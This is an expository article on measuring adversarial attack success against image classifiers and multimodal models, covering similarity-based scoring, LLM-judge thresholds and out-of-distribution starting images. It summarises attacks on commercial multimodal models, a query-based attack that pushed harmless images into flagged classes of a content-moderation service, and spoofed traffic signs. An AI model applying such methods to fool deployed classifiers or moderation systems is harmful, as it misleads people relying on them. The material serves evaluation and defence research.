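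A human judge cannot read millions of answers, so several researchers have tried to put meaning into a formula. The simplest way is to sort the labels into groups and to count a success only when the answer leaves its group. If $g$ assigns each label to a group, the condition is

$$g\big(C(x+\delta)\big)\neq g\big(C(x)\big).$$

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 11 such groups, including dogs, other mammals, birds, vehicles, and a group for food, plants and fungi. Its attack builds the groups into the loss, so the search works against every label in the original group, not just the original label. The paper also reviews an earlier attack that uses a division of 365 scene labels into 60 private and 305 non-private ones to protect privacy. That attack excludes the classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities, then picks its target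 at random from the remaining non-private scenes.

Groups are easy to apply, but a small change in meaning can cross a group boundary while a larger one does not. If dogs are one group and all other mammals are another, an attack that gets a tabby cat classified as a grey whale fails, while one that gets it classified as a Chihuahua succeeds.

A graded measure avoids the edges. The Wu–Palmer similarity of two classes $a$ and $b$ depends on how deep in WordNet their most specific shared category $m$ lies:

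$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b)=\frac{2\,d(m)}{d(a)+d(b)},$$

where $d$ is the depth below the top of the hierarchy. If two breeds at depth 14 share a parent at depth 13, their similarity is 26/28, or 0.93. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* counts an attack as successful only if the similarity between the old answer and the new one is below 0.7. About 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes fall below that line, so the rule excuses only the closest relatives.

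The paper adds a second measure of similarity, taken from the classifier's own weights. The last layer has a list of weights for each class, which acts as a template, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between two templates. "Eggnog" and "mixing bowl" are close by this measure because photographs of eggnog nearly always include a bowl, although, as a drink and a kitchen utensil, they are far apart in WordNet. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Of the four networks, ResNet-152 suffered the least damage by WordNet similarity and the most by template similarity. These measures can also change the ranking of attacks. Universal perturbations, which use one fixed pattern for every image, damaged meaning more than most attacks fitted to single images, since they drove many different pictures toward a small set of classes.

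Both measures still need a threshold. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) adopts the Dissimilarity Metric from earlier work, which uses a rank instead. For each correct class, the evaluator orders the other 999 classes from most to least similar, again using the network's own templates. Scores for successful attacks range from about 0.001, when the image is assigned to the most similar class, to 1, when it is assigned to the least similar. An image that the network still classifies correctly scores 0, and the metric is the average over all images. However, equal ranks may not mean equal damage, because the hundredth most similar class to "beagle" may still be a dog, while for a class with few relatives, even the fifth may be unrelated.

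Filus and Cruz-Duarte looked for a measure of similarity that does not depend on the network under attack. WordNet provides one, but someone has to match every label to an entry by hand, and many pairs of distant classes get identical scores. They instead gave the class names to BERT and TinyLLAMA, which are pretrained on text, and to CLIP, which is pretrained on images with captions. Each model turns a name into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists gives the similarity. This method is quick and yields finely graded scores, but names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, which get the same list of numbers unless someone adds a description.

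They used these similarities to choose targets for five attacks on three ImageNet networks, aiming once at the class most similar to the correct one and once at the least similar. The share of images whose predicted label changed was about the same in both cases. It averaged at least 79.6% with near targets and between 77.5% and 79.7% with far ones, depending on the source of the similarities. The share that reached the chosen target fell from 46–56% with near targets to 39–44% with far ones. A reader could not tell from the rate of label changes alone whether the attacks had aimed at the most similar classes or the least similar.

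### Answers in free text

All of these formulas compare two entries on a list. Even a zero-shot classifier has such a list during a test, because it chooses among class names that its user types in. A model that describes a picture in its own words has no such list, so its answers need a different kind of score.

A common way to score such answers uses keywords. An annotator lists a few words for a picture's main content, such as "dog", "beach" and "ball", and a language model checks how many of them, or their near-synonyms, appear in a description. The description passes if the share of matched keywords reaches a set threshold. "A puppy asleep on a sofa" matches one of the three keywords, which passes a threshold of 0.25 but fails one of 0.5. "A dog on the sand" matches two and passes 0.5, but a threshold of 1.0 requires all three.

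The alternative is to have a language model compare whole descriptions. The attacked model describes the altered image and a reference image, and the language model rates the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1. Under a widely used rule, any score above 0.3 counts as a match.

Researchers have mostly used these scores for targeted attacks, where success means that the description matches a picture the attacker chose. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same attack on commercial models, using images that were not used to prepare it. With three keywords per picture, the thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to one, two and three matches.

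| Condition for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 52.0% | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| At least two keywords | 34.5% | 34.8% | 8.7% |
| All three keywords | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| Judge's score above 0.3 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

The attack and images are the same in every row, but the success rate on GPT-4o ranges from about 10% to over 60%. The paper's headline figure is the highest of the four. The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, so even if every failed attack scored zero, the successful ones averaged at most about 0.44. Under the protocol that Lu and colleagues follow, the judge is instructed to give scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe different things. Many of the successes are probably matches of this kind.

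The choice of score can also change which attack looks better. On Claude, with images used in the preparation, an older attack scored 18.6% and Lu and colleagues' attack scored 17.8% when one keyword was enough. By the judge's score, the older attack got 18.0% and Lu and colleagues' attack got 25.0%.

The judge at least rarely reports a match where there is none. Two older methods fit their changes to particular pictures, and those changes hardly work on other pictures. When Lu and colleagues applied them to new pictures, the success rate on GPT-4o was just over 3% according to the judge, and the one-keyword rate was about 4.5%. The low threshold thus seems to let in loosely related descriptions more than random ones.

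People might not draw the line in the same place. The researchers who introduced the keyword scores checked a fifth of the language model's output by hand. Such a check can show that the model recognises a puppy as a dog, but not that people would call one match out of three a successful attack. To establish that, people would have to judge the pictures and descriptions without seeing the scores, as the online workers did for the classifier's answers in 2017.

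The comparison is reversed for an untargeted attack, which succeeds when the description no longer fits the original picture. A lower similarity threshold therefore makes success harder to reach. Suppose the picture shows a dog with a ball on a beach, and the model answers "a dog on the sand". The attack fails if it has to remove every keyword but succeeds if removing one is enough, even though the description is accurate. The model might well have left out the ball without any attack, so an evaluator would need to score the unaltered images too, as Zhao and colleagues did.

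### When a near miss is dangerous

The defence of the conventional rule is that a small difference in meaning can have serious consequences. Two mushrooms may be close relatives in WordNet and look alike in a photograph, even though one is edible and the other deadly. ImageNet's seven fungus classes include hen-of-the-woods, which is edible, and gyromitra, or false morel, which can be fatal. In Ozbulak and colleagues' data, 544 of the 2,307 transferred fungus images were classified as another fungus. A rule that excuses errors within a WordNet branch would count none of the 544 as successful attacks, whichever species they involved. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* uses 11 groups that would excuse even more errors. It groups fungi with food, so an attack that made a classifier label a false morel as a cauliflower would count as a failure.

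Adjusting the threshold does not solve this. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* suggests setting it according to where the classifier will be used, but changing the threshold does not change which pairs of classes are rated more similar. If the two mushrooms are rated more similar than the mug and the cup, any threshold that counts the mushroom error as a successful attack will also count the cup error. WordNet similarity also gives the same value in both directions, even though labelling a poisonous mushroom edible may be fatal to someone picking mushrooms, while the opposite error only means a missed meal.

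What would solve it is a table of costs, with an entry $c(a,b)$ for the harm done when the correct class is $a$ and the classifier answers $b$. The evaluator would then report the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(y_i,\;C(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The conventional rule is the special case in which every wrong answer has a weight of 1. Scoring by groups gives errors within a group a weight of zero. A mushroom app would need a high weight for labelling a poisonous mushroom edible and a low one for the reverse, and only someone who knows what the app is for can set those weights.

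Zhao and colleagues accept that whether two labels count as related depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone who wants to hide that a photograph shows the inside of their house gains nothing from an attack that changes "bedroom" to "living room". Someone who wants to hide only which room it is might be satisfied. Another of their images has the test label "espresso", and after the attack the service returned "tableware", "dishware" and "serviceware". That attack succeeded if the coffee is what matters in the picture, but not if the cup is.

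The same dependence weakens the rule that every wrong label counts. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* defends that rule with the example of road signs, but it runs its experiments on ImageNet classes and states that it does not attack classifiers in serious real-world settings. The defence is convincing for road signs, because their label set was designed so that each sign calls for a different action. ImageNet's 130 canine classes were not designed that way, so a rate dominated by confusions between them is little evidence of safety or danger on a road.

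An evaluator who does not know how a classifier will be used can still publish its answers from before and after the attack, along with the success rate. A developer of a mushroom app could then weight each mistake by how serious it is for their users, and a researcher who prefers the conventional rule could calculate that score from the same answers. Zhao and colleagues released their judge's decisions for all 400 images.

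## The case for letting the attacker start from any image

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the attack begins with a photograph from a test set. But someone who uploads a picture to a website or puts up a poster beside a road chooses the picture, which need not come from ImageNet or stay within 16 colour levels of any existing photograph. An evaluation that covers only slightly altered test images may therefore miss the easiest attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) similarly argues that deployed networks face more danger from large, visible changes than from invisible ones, provided that a person still sees the same thing in the picture.

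The argument contains two claims that need separate support. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the attack succeeds from starting image $x$ and 0 if it fails. A standard test reports the average of $s$ over a test set $D$, while an attacker who can draw on a larger collection $A$ needs only one image that works:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s(x)\qquad\text{against}\qquad\max_{x\in A}s(x).$$

A larger collection of starting images can never leave the attacker worse off, so freedom of choice helps by definition. Images from outside the test set may or may not be easier to attack on average, which depends on the images and has to be tested.

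*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* tries to show how little the usual tests cover by counting images. With a budget of 16, each pixel can take about 32 of its 256 values, or one in eight. A picture of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 pixels, so the pictures within that budget of any of the 40,152 images in an ImageNet test set make up about one part in $10^{47354}$ of all possible pictures. (The paper prints the exponent as 4,494, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) Tests of small changes therefore leave out nearly all possible pictures, but this matters less than it seems to, because almost all of them are random static that most attackers wouldn't send.

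### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest to test classifiers on any images attackers submitted, not just slightly altered ones from a test set. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that attackers could take a new photograph, rotate an old one, search for a natural picture that the model misclassified, or compute a perturbation. They also had the defending model's code and weights.

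Because there was no perturbation budget to preserve the label, the organisers planned to have at least three people label each submission. An image counted only if all of them said that it definitely contained a bird and definitely did not contain a bicycle, or the reverse. The organisers instructed them to answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other labeller would disagree. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half the picture.

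Unanimity protects the defender from losing on a debatable image. If two labellers see a bird and a third can't tell, a model that answers "bicycle" may have made an understandable mistake. The unanimity rule is also why the organisers chose such an easy task. They wanted one where people could agree on the label of almost any picture and networks were already perfect on ordinary test images, but nobody could write a simple program by hand to solve it.

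A defending model could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To keep it from abstaining on everything, the rules let it abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and required it to label the rest correctly. It could abstain on any number of adversarial images. Half the prize money was reserved for the first model to go 90 days without a confident error, and the other half for attackers.

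Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first tried rotating and shifting the image. The second, SPSA, estimated gradients from the model's outputs and changed each pixel slightly. The third, the boundary attack, used only the predicted labels and kept the overall change small. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, lists the results below, which show each model's accuracy on the 80% of images it was most confident about.

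| Model | Date | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In April 2020 the organisers announced that they were checking the last of these entries and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's page records no launch or winner, and the repository for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* shows no code changes after September 2020.

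The surviving results therefore concern three known attacks, two of them with conventional limits on the size of the change. The organisers warned against reading much into a good score. They built a "defence" that added random noise to each image and replaced the model's scores with a 0 or 1. One pixel attack could no longer follow a steady boundary and the other had no scores for estimating a gradient, so both failed, even though the underlying classifier was no better at telling birds from bicycles. The warm-up entries may have been much sounder than this defence, but nobody could learn from the warm-up how they would do against an attacker free to try something new.

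Like the closed-set test, the contest also accepted only images from the listed classes. The attacker could choose any picture of a bird or a bicycle, but a model would not lose for confidently calling a mushroom a bird.

### Photographs that match a description

Attackers can also search for written descriptions that produce pictures the classifier gets wrong. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with a text-to-image model, a program that draws a picture from a written description. The attack was untargeted and had no starting image. The correct label was the animal named in the description.

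Each description followed a template with blanks for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the angle of view.

1. Write 20 descriptions of one animal, with random words in the blanks.
2. Draw pictures from each description and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Add a small bonus if CLIP finds that the pictures match the animal's name.
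4. Combine words from high-scoring descriptions, with an occasional random change.
5. Remove two words of the lowest-scoring description from the vocabulary, and repeat for up to eight rounds.

The main target was ResNet-101, a standard image network, which Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned on ten kinds of animal to over 98% accuracy on that dataset. It misclassified 1.0% of pictures generated from a plain request for the animal, 29.3% of those with random words in the blanks, and 85.7% of those from the optimised descriptions. Among the most successful descriptions, 61.0% included "green", 53.3% "stretching" and 46.3% "foggy".

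An artificial picture of a green cat in fog may not resemble anything a camera would produce, so Zhu and colleagues also searched Google for real photographs with phrases such as "a cat is stretching" and "a horse in a foggy day". ResNet-101 misclassified 21 of the 50 photographs they collected (42.0%), none of which had been altered to fool it, compared with 7 of 50 photographs found with random words (14.0%). With such small samples, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11 and 45 percentage points, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

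The result supports letting the attacker start from any image more directly than the generated pictures do. A classifier can score above 98% on a test set of mostly clear, upright animals, but that score may be little evidence of its accuracy on photographs taken in fog. An attacker who knows this can use a search engine to find images the classifier gets wrong, instead of using gradients to make them.

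When the attacker can start from any image, the correct label may be unclear. A search for a horse in fog may return a picture in which the horse is a grey smudge, and an error on it would be hard to blame on the classifier. Zhu and colleagues measured this problem for the generated pictures by asking ten volunteers to rate, from 1 to 10, how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP bonus and 3.3 without it. A search that rewards only errors can evidently succeed by producing pictures in which the animal is barely visible. Even an average of 8.1 falls short of the unanimous agreement that the bird-or-bicycle contest would have required.

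### What human judges can check

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to make such checks systematic for attacks that visibly change an existing photograph, for instance by recolouring it. They start with a definition that assumes one correct label for the original image $x$ and a classifier that gets it right. The altered image $x'$ must then meet three conditions:

- people most often give $x'$ the same label as $x$
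- the classifier gives $x'$ a different label from the one people give it
- people rate $x'$ as about equally likely to have been modified as real images from the same source

The condition on meaning is weaker than the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest. If two of three labellers call a recoloured bird a bird and the third is unsure, the image qualifies because "bird" is still the most common label, whereas it would have been rejected under the contest's rules.

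The experiments test whether the adversarial images look unmodified. Each participant saw 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial images in random order, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before starting, participants had to pass a colour blindness test, because many of the attacks change colours. They also had to spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Six more images were used to check that they were paying attention. Of the 128 people recruited for the first attack, 38 failed one of these three checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, leaving 74.

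Fazlija and colleagues start by assuming that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differ by more than 0.2 points, and the attack passes only if the data rule this out. The usual test starts by assuming no difference, so it may find no significant difference simply because it had too few participants. Real images are a demanding but imperfect standard, since participants in the first experiment gave them an average of 0.92, closer to "probably real" than to "definitely real".

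All six attacks failed when 346 people rated their images. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The language model GPT-4o, which the researchers tried as a cheap first screen, also consistently flagged the images from four of the six. Claims that these attacks produce natural-looking pictures had mostly rested on automated measures or small surveys.

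An edited picture can fail this realism test and still keep its meaning. People can tell that a picture of a blue dog has been edited, but they still see a dog. A seamless edit that turned a beagle into a cat would look real, but it would change the meaning, and the classifier would be right to answer "cat". Evaluators also have to ask people what each picture shows and compare the answers with those for the original to establish that the meaning survived. The realism ratings are useful mainly when an attacker needs to get a picture past a person as well as a machine.

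The definition also excludes pictures made from scratch, such as those by Zhu and colleagues, because it compares every altered image with an original. It excludes the mushroom shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier too, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

### Starting from images outside the label set

Even without an attack, networks can be confident about pictures of things they have no class for. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. It was over 99% accurate on digits and about 86% confident on printed letters. But an attacker who starts with such a picture cannot count on getting a particular answer or a confident one.

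In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the attacker then alters the picture. They used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training dataset, they took starting images from five outside sources: the other two training datasets, the VOC12 collection of everyday photographs, 10,000 random photographs from the internet, and 10,000 images of random noise. They made sure the outside photographs showed none of the network's own classes.

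The researchers used only targeted attacks, usually aiming for a label they chose at random from those other than the network's current prediction. They ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps with white-box access and limited how much each pixel could change.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rose quickly to 100% as the budget grew toward 8, whether the attack started from CIFAR-10 or outside images. Outside images gave the attacker no advantage at that point, because the attack already succeeded on every ordinary test image. Altering the outside images did, however, let the attacker choose the predicted class. The network classified unaltered digits mostly as a few classes and almost never as others, but after the alteration its average confidence in the chosen class was at least 99% for every class and every outside dataset.

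The defended networks showed a much larger difference. Two used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Two others used provable training, which lowers a mathematical upper bound on the attacker's success around the training images. The last used adversarial logit pairing, an extension of adversarial training to ImageNet that other researchers had already broken. The table gives the success rate of PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a random target. An asterisk marks images from the network's own dataset.

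| Starting images | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, adversarial | MNIST, provable | CIFAR-10, provable | ImageNet, logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5%* | 5.1% | 0.6%* | 3.9% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 22.9%* | 67.2% | 15.1%* | 100% |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 44.9% | 72.1% | 23.4% | 99.4%* |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 54.9% | 68.7% | 26.4% | 99.9% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 46.3% | 58.4% | 19.8% | 100% |
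| Random noise | 100% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 29.1% | 48.5% |

The paper's headline claim, that attacks starting from outside images can succeed up to four times as often, comes from the second column, where the success rate rises from 22.9% on CIFAR-10 images to 87.9% on noise. With outside photographs as starting images, the rate roughly doubles. The ratios are much larger for the MNIST networks, because attacks on digits almost never succeed, while attacks on photographs succeed at least 95% of the time against adversarial training and 58% to 72% of the time against provable training. But the budget for the adversarially trained MNIST network was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8 and enough to change a photograph visibly.

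Outside images are not always easier to attack with. Attacks that started from digits reached a chosen CIFAR-10 class only 5.1% of the time, far less often than attacks that started from CIFAR-10's own pictures. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' structure is part of the reason. For the ImageNet network, noise was the hardest starting point. Depending on the dataset, an evaluator who tried only one could have concluded that outside images are a grave threat or hardly a threat at all.

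The size of the advantage also depends on the budget. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a second set of results compares three budgets.

| Starting images | Budget 1 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 22.9% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
| VOC12 | 3.5% | 54.9% | 91.0% |
| Random noise | 11.0% | 88.6% | 100% |

Noise is more than eight times as successful as CIFAR-10 images at the smallest budget and about one and a half times as successful at the largest. The ratio falls because a success rate can't go above 100%. Most of the fourfold advantage also disappeared when the researchers targeted the class that the network considered least likely. At a budget of 8, noise then succeeded 7.1% of the time and CIFAR-10 images 5.1% of the time.

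### Why robustness stays near the training images

Adversarial training shows why robustness might not carry over to other pictures. In its simplest form, it chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average worst-case loss around the training images:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Every term in the formula concerns the neighbourhood of some training image $x_i$. If the images are CIFAR-10 photographs, training pushes the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each cat and each truck. Test images come from the same source, so the network's answers tend to be stable around them too. No term covers the region around a landscape or a field of static, so the network may change its answer there after a very small change to the image.

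The networks' confidence on unaltered pictures fits this explanation fairly well. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 93% on CIFAR-10 images, about 75% on the three collections of outside photographs and 52% on noise. Across these groups, the attack succeeded more often where confidence was lower. Digits are an exception, since the network was less confident on them (81%) than on CIFAR-10 images, but the attack succeeded less often. Low confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

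Provable training has the same limitation. A certificate for one image of a digit covers the permitted changes to that image, not a photograph of a street. The success rates of 58% to 79% for outside images on the MNIST network do not contradict any certificate, but they show how little of the space of possible pictures the guarantee covers. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the network was trained for a budget of 2 and attacked at 8, so even its resistance on CIFAR-10 images was tested beyond the range it was trained for. Sehwag and colleagues used that network, which was 66.2% accurate on ordinary images, because provable training at a budget of 8 left accuracy at only 27.1%.

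Training on outside images gives some protection, even against unfamiliar sources, but a developer can't collect examples of everything an attacker might send. Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class to the CIFAR-10 network and trained it adversarially to assign 5,000 ImageNet images to that class. The success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and training on VOC12 instead lowered it to 15.8%. But after training on internet photographs, attacks starting from noise still succeeded 42.3% of the time. Even when a network was trained on four outside datasets at once, including VOC12, attacks starting from VOC12 images succeeded 31.6% of the time, and 80.2% at a budget of 16.

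*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* and *SCOOTER*, the two later studies described above, add evidence that protection against small changes is narrow, though neither repeats this comparison between inside and outside starting images. Pictures that Zhu and colleagues optimised against a ResNet also fooled two adversarially trained networks in 88% and 91% of cases. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes and still obtained thousands of adversarial images. In both studies the pictures were supposed to show a listed class, so the networks failed on subjects they had learned to recognise.

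### What targeted results imply for untargeted attacks

Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for testing only targeted attacks. Targeted attacks are harder, and images from outside the network's classes have no correct label, which makes untargeted success difficult to define and to compare with the ordinary case.

The researchers always chose a random target that differed from the network's current prediction, so every targeted success also changed the prediction. If success means changing the prediction, an untargeted attacker starting from noise could use the same altered images and would succeed at least 87.9% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

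The fourfold ratio does not carry over to untargeted attacks, because ordinary images are also much easier to attack without a target. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by the same method, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, and twenty steps of untargeted PGD reduced that accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. The attack changed at least 47.5% of the correct answers, so even if every attack from noise succeeded, its success rate would be only about 2.1 times as high. Outside photographs might offer an even smaller advantage or none, and we can't tell which from the targeted results.

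Under the conventional rule, the comparison is meaningless for images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, because every answer already counts as wrong, as with the mushroom.

### Detectors that rely on confidence

A developer might hope to catch unfamiliar images before the classifier labels them. Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors that flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before applying softmax and adjusts the image slightly, which widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other method trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes for unfamiliar images. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

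ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered outside images. After an attack with a budget of 8, it missed between 69% and 82% of those that had started as photographs or digits, and with a budget of 16 it missed at least 97%. An ordinary targeted attack makes the network confident in the chosen class, and the detector accepts images that the network classifies with high confidence, so the attacker doesn't have to design a separate attack to get past the detector.

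The results for noise images were again different. ODIN missed hardly any altered noise images when paired with a DenseNet, but nearly all of them when paired with another network. The second detector did better against the attack, missing about 47% of altered ImageNet pictures at either budget, compared with 16.5% of unaltered ones. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that its gradients gave the attack little useful information, in which case a better attack might make it miss more. Later work has tested other detectors, as well as classifiers that can decline to answer.

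They also tried two detectors designed to recognise adversarial changes. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the picture. On the CIFAR-10 network, it missed every attack, whether the attack started from a CIFAR-10 image or an outside one. MagNet uses a second network trained to reconstruct familiar pictures, and flags any it reconstructs poorly. On CIFAR-10, it missed about 90% of attacks from CIFAR-10 images and up to 97.3% of those from outside images. On MNIST, however, starting from an outside image was a serious handicap for the attacker. MagNet missed 32.3% of attacks from digits but no more than 1.2% of those from outside images, because a photograph looks so unlike a digit that the reconstruction error was about ten times MagNet's limit.

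### When a strange image can do harm

A picture of static that a classifier calls an aeroplane may have little practical importance. No person would mistake it for one, and an attacker who simply wants the answer "aeroplane" can submit a photograph of an aeroplane. This objection is strongest against the highest success rates in the study. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who starts from noise has no content to preserve and could exceed the perturbation budget. They keep the budget to measure how close adversarial images lie to arbitrary points. The 87.9% success rate is therefore better evidence about the network's behaviour far from its training images than about a likely attack.

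Letting the attacker start from any image makes sense for systems that act on a confident answer before anyone looks at the picture. Sehwag and colleagues attacked one such system, the content moderation service of Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. Its model sorted pictures into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". The researchers could see only the model's scores, so they estimated its gradients by submitting slightly different versions of each picture. They started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of noise, all of which the service rated safe. They were able to alter every image to make the service place it in any of the other four classes. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the average confidence in the wrong class was 0.7.

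A person would know at once that one of these digits was harmless, but someone would still have to look at it. An attacker could use fake accounts to post a flood of such pictures and waste human moderators' time. The attacker gains here because the pictures look innocent. Something similar reportedly happened by accident when software that London's Metropolitan Police were testing to find nudity on seized devices kept flagging pictures of deserts.

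Road signs are a more dangerous example. Sehwag and colleagues printed altered logos and custom signs that a traffic-sign classifier misclassified as real signs under varying light and angles. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on its test images, yet it gave the custom signs the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time. An attacker could also put up a genuine stop sign, but drivers would see it and the authorities would probably remove it. A logo that only a vehicle's camera system classifies as a stop sign could stay in place for much longer.

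In both cases the attacker has a reason to keep the picture's original appearance, so results for photographs and logos are better evidence of danger than results for noise. The cases differ in whether the classifier has a correct label to choose. A handwritten digit is unlike the pictures that moderators usually see, but "safe" is still the right label for it, so the conventional scoring rule works. A classifier whose only classes are traffic signs has no correct label for a company logo.

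## What counts as success when the image has no correct label

When a CIFAR-10 classifier is given an image of a mushroom, the conventional success rate is 100% with or without an attack, because every available label is wrong. Subtracting the initial error rate gives zero for every attack, so the result doesn't distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

An evaluator therefore has to do without the correct label. Three replacements need only the network's own outputs:

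- prediction change: $C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)$
- confident acceptance: $\max_i F_i(x+\delta)\ge\tau$, for a confidence threshold $\tau$ such as 0.9
- feature displacement: $\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\le s$, for a similarity threshold $s$

Here $f(x)$ is the picture's feature vector, the list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

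An attack can succeed under one of these criteria and fail under another. Suppose the network classifies the mushroom as a frog with 53% confidence. An attack that changes the prediction to "ship" at 45% succeeds under prediction change and fails under confident acceptance. An attack that keeps "frog" and raises the confidence to 97% has the opposite results.

### Prediction change may come cheap

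Prediction change measures how unstable the classifier's output is. If every mushroom in a photo album is labeled "frog", the labels are wrong but the mushrooms are still grouped together, and an attack that scatters them over several classes makes the album harder to use. But if a user needs each label to be correct, changing "frog" to "ship" only replaces one wrong label with another.

Such a move may also take very little effort. In a small illustration by Sehwag and colleagues, the mean confidence of CIFAR-10 models was 0.99 on pictures of the listed classes and 0.53 on outside pictures. Treat these means as two single predictions. The softmax makes the gap between the top two logits equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences:

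$$Z_1-Z_2=\ln\frac{F_1}{F_2}.$$

At a confidence of 0.99, the runner-up has at most 0.01, so the gap is at least $\ln 99$, or 4.6. At 0.53, the other nine classes share 0.47. The gap is 0.12 if the runner-up has all of it, and about 2.3 if the nine have equal shares. The outside picture's gap is therefore at most about half that of the ordinary picture, and possibly far smaller. (Real predictions vary around a mean, so some outside pictures will have larger gaps.)

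A small gap means a nearby decision boundary only if the logits respond to the pixels about equally strongly in both pictures. Under an L-infinity budget, a rough estimate of the change needed is

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\|\nabla_x(Z_1-Z_2)\|_1}.$$

The denominator is how much the gap shrinks when every colour value moves one level in its most damaging direction. If it shrinks by 0.5, a gap of 4.6 takes about nine levels to close and a gap of 1 takes two. If the logits respond only a tenth as strongly around the outside picture, its gap of 1 takes 20 levels, and the picture is harder to attack despite the low confidence. This may be why the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on the digits despite its lower confidence.

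To measure how much the attack's search for a damaging direction adds to the prediction-change rate, an evaluator can add random noise of the same size to the same pictures as a control and count how many predicted labels change. If noise alone changes the labels of 40% of the mushroom pictures and the attack changes 60%, the search has added 20 percentage points.

### Confident acceptance

An attack can be counted as successful if the classifier confidently assigns the image to a class it knows, even though the image belongs to none of them. For example, a self-service till that classifies a glove as an apple with high confidence may charge for an apple, whereas with low confidence it might call an attendant.

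Confident acceptance needs a different attack from prediction change. At a decision boundary the top two classes have equal confidence, so neither can exceed 50%. An attack that stops just across the boundary, as DeepFool does, will therefore usually fail a threshold of 0.9. An attacker who wants confident acceptance should instead raise the leading logit, which may well belong to the class the network already preferred. In the mushroom example, raising the "frog" logit by 2.1 while the others stay fixed increases the confidence from 53% to 90%. The predicted label is still "frog", so an evaluator who counts only changed labels would miss the attack.

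The criterion can also count a picture as a success for the attack when the classifier would have accepted it anyway. For example, the network that was about 86% confident on printed letters would accept many of them unaltered at a threshold of 0.8. An evaluator can test only pictures that start below the threshold, or report the acceptance rate before and after the attack. Even then, the result depends on the threshold, and a system that uses a different score to accept or reject pictures may behave differently.

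### Feature displacement

Image search, duplicate detection and face matching compare feature vectors and don't use the predicted class. An attack can therefore degrade their results without changing any label. Feature displacement measures how far the attack moves the image in that feature space.

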